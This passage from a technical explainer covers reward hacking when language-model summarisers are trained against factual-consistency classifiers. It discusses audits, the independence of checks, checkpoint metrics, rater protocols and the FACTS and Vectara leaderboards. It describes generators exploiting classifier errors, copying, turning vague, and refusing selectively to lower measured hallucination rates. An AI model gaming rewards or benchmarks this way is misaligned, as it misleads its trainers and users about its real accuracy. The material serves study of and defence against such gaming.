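| GRPO, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

Without audits, the reward from the checker approached its maximum while correct answers nearly disappeared. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses almost completely reversed this and took an average of 72 labels per run.

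The audits changed the direction of each update. Let *g* be the direction in weight space that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and *h* the direction that most increases accepted errors, estimated from the audited responses. Moving against *h* makes the errors rarer but may also make correct responses rarer, since both depend on the same weights. The researchers therefore moved against

h − (g · h / ‖g‖²) × g

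which is *h* without the part that lies along *g*. To a first approximation, this leaves the acceptance rate alone, so every accepted error that disappears makes room for a correct response. Correctness rose faster with this adjustment, reaching 85.0% after five rounds compared with 65.6% without it. By the end, the simpler method had caught up, with 98.4% after full auditing and 96.1% after auditing a quarter.

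The simpler method is close to penalizing each failed audit. Suppose an accepted output gets a reward of 1, the trainer audits a share *a* of accepted outputs, and an output that fails its audit gets −L instead. The average reward for an accepted error is then (1 − a) − a × L, which is negative only if L is greater than (1 − a)/a. L must therefore exceed 3 if the trainer audits a quarter of accepted outputs, and 19 if it audits 5%. Such large, rare penalties make the updates noisy. Audits are also useful only if they find some errors. In this experiment, more than half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, whereas a good consistency classifier might wrongly accept a few in a hundred.

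For a consistency classifier, the auditor would be a person or a stronger model that reads the full source. In the earlier cost example, having GPT-4 audit 5% of the sentences would add about $500 to the $22 for scoring all of them with MiniCheck-FT5. The audits in the experiment always revealed the correct label, but a stronger model makes mistakes, and it may well share some with the classifier, such as accepting a true detail that the source doesn't mention. Audits by that model cannot remove the shared errors, so people have to check at least some of its verdicts.

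### Whether each new check becomes another target

A relevance judge, a writing judge and an auditing model all make mistakes, and once their scores are part of the reward, training favours outputs that exploit those mistakes too. By this argument, each remedy only shifts the reward hacking to another model's mistakes. The generator also receives a new score for each of several hundred thousand outputs, whereas people can supply perhaps a few thousand labels to correct the scores. With enough optimisation, training should find any errors that remain.

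This is probably right about unlimited training, but real runs stop long before that. An exploitable reward is still good enough if writing a good summary is an easier way to a high score than finding a text that fools every check at once. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, the generator trained directly on the verdicts of a relevance judge with only 8 billion weights. GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers, which should not have happened if the generator had merely learned to fool the judge. Random audits are also harder to evade than a fixed check, because the generator cannot behave differently on the outputs that will be audited.

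A trainer can also leave a check out of the reward and use it only to decide when to stop or which run to keep. This still selects for outputs that pass the check, but much more weakly than including it in the reward would. Picking the best of 20 runs uses the check's result 20 times, whereas a reward uses it for every output in every run.

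## Checking whether the trained generator has improved

The reward almost always rises during training, so a rise is poor evidence that the outputs have become more consistent. Testing the finished generator with the same classifier doesn't help, because the classifier will again accept any kind of inconsistent output it wrongly accepted during training, and training may have made such outputs more common. Yu and colleagues used one detector for both training and testing, and they warn readers to interpret their results with this in mind.

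### How independent a check is

Changing the classifier's threshold makes the check almost no more independent of the reward, because it changes how many outputs pass but not how they rank. In the earlier worked example, the inconsistent outputs that the classifier wrongly accepted scored 0.99, while the consistent outputs it accepted scored 0.90. A threshold high enough to reject those inconsistent outputs would also reject all the consistent ones.

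Scoring the generator's output with a second classifier helps only if that classifier makes different mistakes from the one used as the reward model. Two classifiers trained on similar text may both accept swapped dates, for example, or a true detail that the source never mentions. When the generator learns to exploit a mistake they share, both scores rise, and the second score seems to confirm an improvement that may not be real.

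To measure this overlap directly, a trainer can have people find 100 inconsistent outputs that the reward classifier accepted, then score them with the second classifier. If the second classifier rejects 80, it is a useful check, but if it rejects only 20, it makes most of the same mistakes as the reward classifier, however well each does on a benchmark such as LLM-AggreFact. The test is worth repeating late in training, when the generator's errors may have changed.

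A metric that uses a different method is usually more independent of the reward classifier than a different model using the same method. Q², for example, relies on questions and answers, so it should fail for partly different reasons than an entailment classifier. In Roit and colleagues' run with the weaker KL penalty, the final Q² score was far below the reward classifier's acceptance rate and close to the share of summaries that human raters found supported. The close match is probably a coincidence, because Q² doesn't measure the share of fully supported summaries, and before training its score was well above the raters' figure. The rise in Q² therefore confirms that the generator improved, but not by how much.

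Another option is to check the generator's output claim by claim. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* evaluated long answers this way, using GPT-4.1 to split them into claims and GPT-4.1-mini to check whether retrieved passages supported each one. The evaluation used different models and a different unit of text from the binary reward, and applied a stricter rule. It was more like the competing claim-based reward, so it is unlikely to have favoured the binary reward, which still scored higher.

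People are the most independent check because their mistakes have the least to do with the classifier's training data. But they are slow and expensive, and persuasive writing can mislead them, as it did in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A sensible compromise is to run automatic checks on every checkpoint (a saved version of the generator) and have people read outputs from a few.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

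Each checkpoint should answer the same few hundred held-out prompts with the same sampling settings. When Roit and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, both consistency and length changed.

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Reward | the average score from the classifier used in training |
| Independent consistency | the average score from a check with a different model and method |
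| Length | the average number of words, with the share of refusals alongside |
| Supported claims | the average number of distinct claims per output that the source supports |
| Copying | coverage and density |
| Relevance | how often an outside judge prefers the output to the starting generator's |
| Unrelated abilities | tests of conversation, instruction following, reasoning and programming |

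Coverage and density both depend on the copied fragments in an output, which are the longest runs of words that also appear in the source. A fragment can be a single word.

coverage = sum of fragment lengths / number of words in the output

density = sum of squared fragment lengths / number of words in the output

Squaring makes one long fragment count for more than many short ones. Summary A of the Harwick news item, "Harwick will close the Mill Street bridge to cars from 1 March because of cracks in its supports", has 18 words. If we ignore punctuation, its fragments have lengths of 1, 11, 1, 2 and 2, so its coverage is 17/18, or 0.94, and its density is 131/18, or 7.3. The paraphrase "From the start of March, nobody may drive a car over the Mill Street bridge" has 15 words and shares five fragments of one word and one of four with the news item. Its coverage is 0.60 and its density is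 1.4. The news item supports both sentences, so their consistency scores would be nearly the same.

In Roit and colleagues' run with the weaker penalty, coverage rose from 68.9% to 75.0%, but density rose only from 0.79 to 0.98. The generator was using more of the article's vocabulary without copying long passages. Roit and colleagues took the higher coverage as a sign of fewer invented details, because those often bring in words that the article doesn't contain. Normal values vary between datasets, so the right comparison is with the starting generator on the same prompts. On Reddit posts, for example, the supervised model already had a coverage of 91.4% and a density of 3.86.

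The choice of tests for unrelated abilities also matters. The continuous reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* lowered the model's Arena-Hard score from 18.7 to 14.9, about as sharply as it lowered the AlpacaEval score. But the model's scores barely changed on school mathematics problems (92.8 to 92.2) and one programming test (83.5 to 83.4), so a team that tested only mathematics and programming would have missed the damage.

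The researchers stopped training if a checkpoint's score fell by more than 10% on any of their ten tests. Fixing such a rule in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result. The rule is quite strict for low scores, since a 10% drop from 18.7 is less than two points and could easily be due to chance. Using a test to decide when to stop also makes the chosen checkpoint look slightly better on that test than it is, so the final comparison should use new prompts.

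### What the measurements show together

None of these measures is enough alone. Outputs may be shorter because they contain fewer errors or because they leave out useful facts, and a higher consistency score can come from copying the source text. The table shows which combinations of results to expect from some common changes in the generator.

| What the generator has learned | Reward | Independent score | Length | Supported claims | Density | Win rate |
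|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To make fewer errors | up | up | steady | steady or up | steady | steady or up |
| To leave out doubtful details | up | up | down | steady | steady | steady |
| To say little, or only vague things | up | up | usually down | down | steady | down |
| To copy | up | up | varies | varies | up | usually down |
| To add true but irrelevant statements | up | up | up | up | steady | down |
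| To exploit mistakes of the reward classifier | up | steady or down | steady | steady or down | steady | steady |
| To exploit mistakes that both checks share | up | up | steady | seems steady or up | steady | steady |

The number of supported claims shows whether a generator has become usefully cautious, leaving out mostly unsupported claims, or just vague, leaving out supported ones too. With the binary reward, for instance, biographies lost more than half of their claims but almost none of the correct ones. The count should exclude repetitions, because otherwise a generator that restates one fact five times will seem more informative.

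In real runs, a generator can learn several of these habits at once. The generator Pham and colleagues trained became briefer and copied more in the same run. The last row of the table is the most worrying because it looks like a real improvement. If the shared mistake is to accept true details that are missing from the source, coverage may fall as the generator adds outside names and numbers. Otherwise, only people are likely to notice the mistake.

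### Auditing accepted outputs

People can estimate how much of a rise in the classifier's score reflects real improvement by labeling random samples of the outputs it accepts, for example 300 from before the generator is trained and 300 from after.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the classifier accepts | 60% | 90% |
| Inconsistent outputs among the 300 checked | 15 | 60 |
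| Share of accepted outputs that are inconsistent | 5% ± 2.5 points | 20% ± 4.5 points |
| Accepted and consistent, as a share of all outputs | 57% | 72% |
| Accepted but inconsistent, as a share of all outputs | 3% | 18% |

The margins are 95% confidence intervals, calculated as 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share found inconsistent and *n* is 300. The fourth row is the acceptance rate times the share of accepted outputs that are consistent, or 0.60 × 0.95 before training and 0.90 × 0.80 after.

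The classifier's acceptance rate rose by 30 percentage points, but the share of outputs that were both accepted and consistent rose by only 15 points (between about 11 and 19, allowing for sampling error). So half of the apparent gain is real, and the other half is inconsistent outputs that the classifier accepts. If the classifier also screens outputs before users see them, the outputs they see are now four times as likely to be inconsistent.

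Even the 15 points may overstate the improvement, because the audit ignores consistent outputs that the classifier rejected. Suppose 30% of rejected outputs were consistent both before and after training. They would have made up 12% of all outputs before training, bringing the consistent total to 69%, and 3% after training, bringing it to 75%. The true gain would then be only 6 points, and the other 9 would come from the generator learning to phrase consistent statements in ways the classifier accepts. Checking about 100 rejected outputs from before training and 100 from after would give a rough estimate of this effect.

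The outputs must come from the generator checkpoint being evaluated. We cannot infer anything about the outputs after training from the 5% error rate before training or from the classifier's error rate on a benchmark.

### How people should rate the outputs

Roit and colleagues used a good basic protocol. Their 11 raters received two pages of instructions and completed a training round of 10 examples. The questions were yes-or-no, because a middle option would have let raters avoid hard decisions. Raters judged that the article supported a summary if they could put "According to the news article" in front of it. If they couldn't, they marked the unsupported phrase.

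The marked phrases let others check a rater's decision and see which errors remain. Separate questions also matter because a summary can capture the main idea but get a detail wrong, or be fully supported but miss the point. It would be better to also ask raters whether the summary leaves out anything important.

Raters comparing checkpoints should see outputs for the same prompts in random order, without knowing which checkpoint produced them or how the classifier scored them. They also need the full source and enough time to read it. If one group rates the early outputs and another rates the later ones months afterwards, a difference in the raters' strictness could look like a change in the generator.

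Three raters per output are enough for a majority decision, and the results should include how often they agreed. Roit and colleagues' three raters all agreed on whether the output was supported in 60% of cases. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees, so the average agreement between two raters was 0.60 + 0.40/3, or 73%. About 35% of all answers were "yes", so two raters would agree 55% of the time by chance, which makes the kappa roughly 0.4. That is only moderate agreement, but it is much better than the agreement among the crowd workers who judged real summaries for FactCC.

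Several ratings of one output give less information than the same number of ratings spread over different outputs. The published margin of error for the best generator, 5.6 points, comes from counting 300 ratings of 100 summaries as 300 independent observations. If raters always agreed, there would be only 100 independent observations and the margin would be 9.7 points. The true margin is somewhere in between. The main result holds either way, but the difference could matter when comparing two similar checkpoints.

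### FACTS Grounding

Public tests also need a judge, and two well-known ones choose theirs differently. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) gives a model a document, a request and instructions to follow. Three judges from different companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, first decide whether the answer properly addresses the request. If it doesn't, it fails, even if everything in it is correct. The judges then check the remaining answers against the document. The final score is an average over the judges and 1,719 examples.

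The first stage prevents the simplest way of gaming the score. It would presumably reject "Harwick council held a vote" as a summary, even though the news item supports it. But it only sets a minimum, so a short answer that barely passes scores as high as an excellent one. A single final score also doesn't show whether a model lost points for unsupported statements or for answers that missed the request.

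An updated version became one of four parts of a larger suite in December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gives grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5 and 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro, each with a margin of about two points. It also lists Claude 4 Sonnet at 56.1% and o4-mini at 29.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score because it was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at recalling facts and using search, although it was worse at keeping to a document. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. These scores all predate the strongest models of late 2026, but they suggest that grounding was improving slowly.

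In *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, the journalism network Hacks/Hackers objects that Google made the test and a Google model topped the suite. Using judges from three companies reduces the risk of favouritism. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) also puts Kaggle, a data science platform, in charge of the private examples and the testing, but Google owns Kaggle. GPT-5.2 later took the lead, so a competitor can win. Hacks/Hackers also objects that the conditions are artificial, since a newsroom has messier documents and less time.

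### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara uses only its own detector, HHEM, to judge summaries. Each model summarises the same articles, and a summary counts as hallucinated if HHEM scores it below 0.5. The version of the benchmark launched in late 2025 has over 7,700 private articles, up from 1,000, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are technically complex, such as extracts from manuals for electronic devices. Hallucination rates rose for most models and were higher on long and complex articles.

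At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Larger reasoning models did worse, with 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro and over 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. The ranking on FACTS Grounding was very different, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro near the top. Part of the reason may be that Vectara tells models in its prompt not to infer anything, so a model may lose points for drawing sound conclusions from an article.

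The ranking also doesn't reward informative summaries. The prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length but sets no minimum. Vectara publishes average lengths and answer rates, which help readers spot very short summaries and frequent refusals, but it doesn't adjust the hallucination rate for either. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 10% of the articles but refuses to summarise exactly half of these. Its answer rate is 95%, just enough for Vectara's chart of the 25 best models, and its measured hallucination rate falls to 5.3%. In practice, the model would also refuse some articles it would have summarised correctly, so the same number of refusals would lower the rate less.

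When hallucination rates are this low, HHEM's mistakes can change how models rank. Suppose HHEM catches 80% of hallucinated summaries. Model X hallucinates in 2% of its summaries, but it paraphrases freely, so HHEM wrongly flags 4% of its good summaries. Model Y hallucinates in 4% but stays close to the article's wording, so HHEM wrongly flags only 2% of its good summaries. X then has a measured rate of 5.5% and Y 5.1%, although Y hallucinates twice as often.

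Such detectors may be inaccurate on difficult cases. *FaithBench* (2024), a set of human-labelled summaries from ten language models, found that even the best detectors had an accuracy near 50%. *FaithBench* deliberately collected cases on which detectors disagreed, so this figure doesn't apply to ordinary summaries. But a generator trained against a detector has probably lost most of its obvious errors, so many of its remaining errors may be similarly difficult to detect.

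Because of such limitations, Tamber and colleagues built Vectara's second leaderboard around FaithJudge, a language model that judges new outputs using human-labelled examples of hallucinations. The leaderboard also covers question answering and descriptions of structured data. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B, but these can't be compared directly with the rates from HHEM because the tasks differ.

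Vectara also sells HHEM, so it has a commercial interest in the detector's reputation. The more practical problem for anyone training a generator is that HHEM can be used as the reward. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* used an open version this way. A generator trained like this could do well on Vectara's leaderboard by exploiting HHEM's mistakes. The private articles would not prevent this, because HHEM would be both the reward and the judge.
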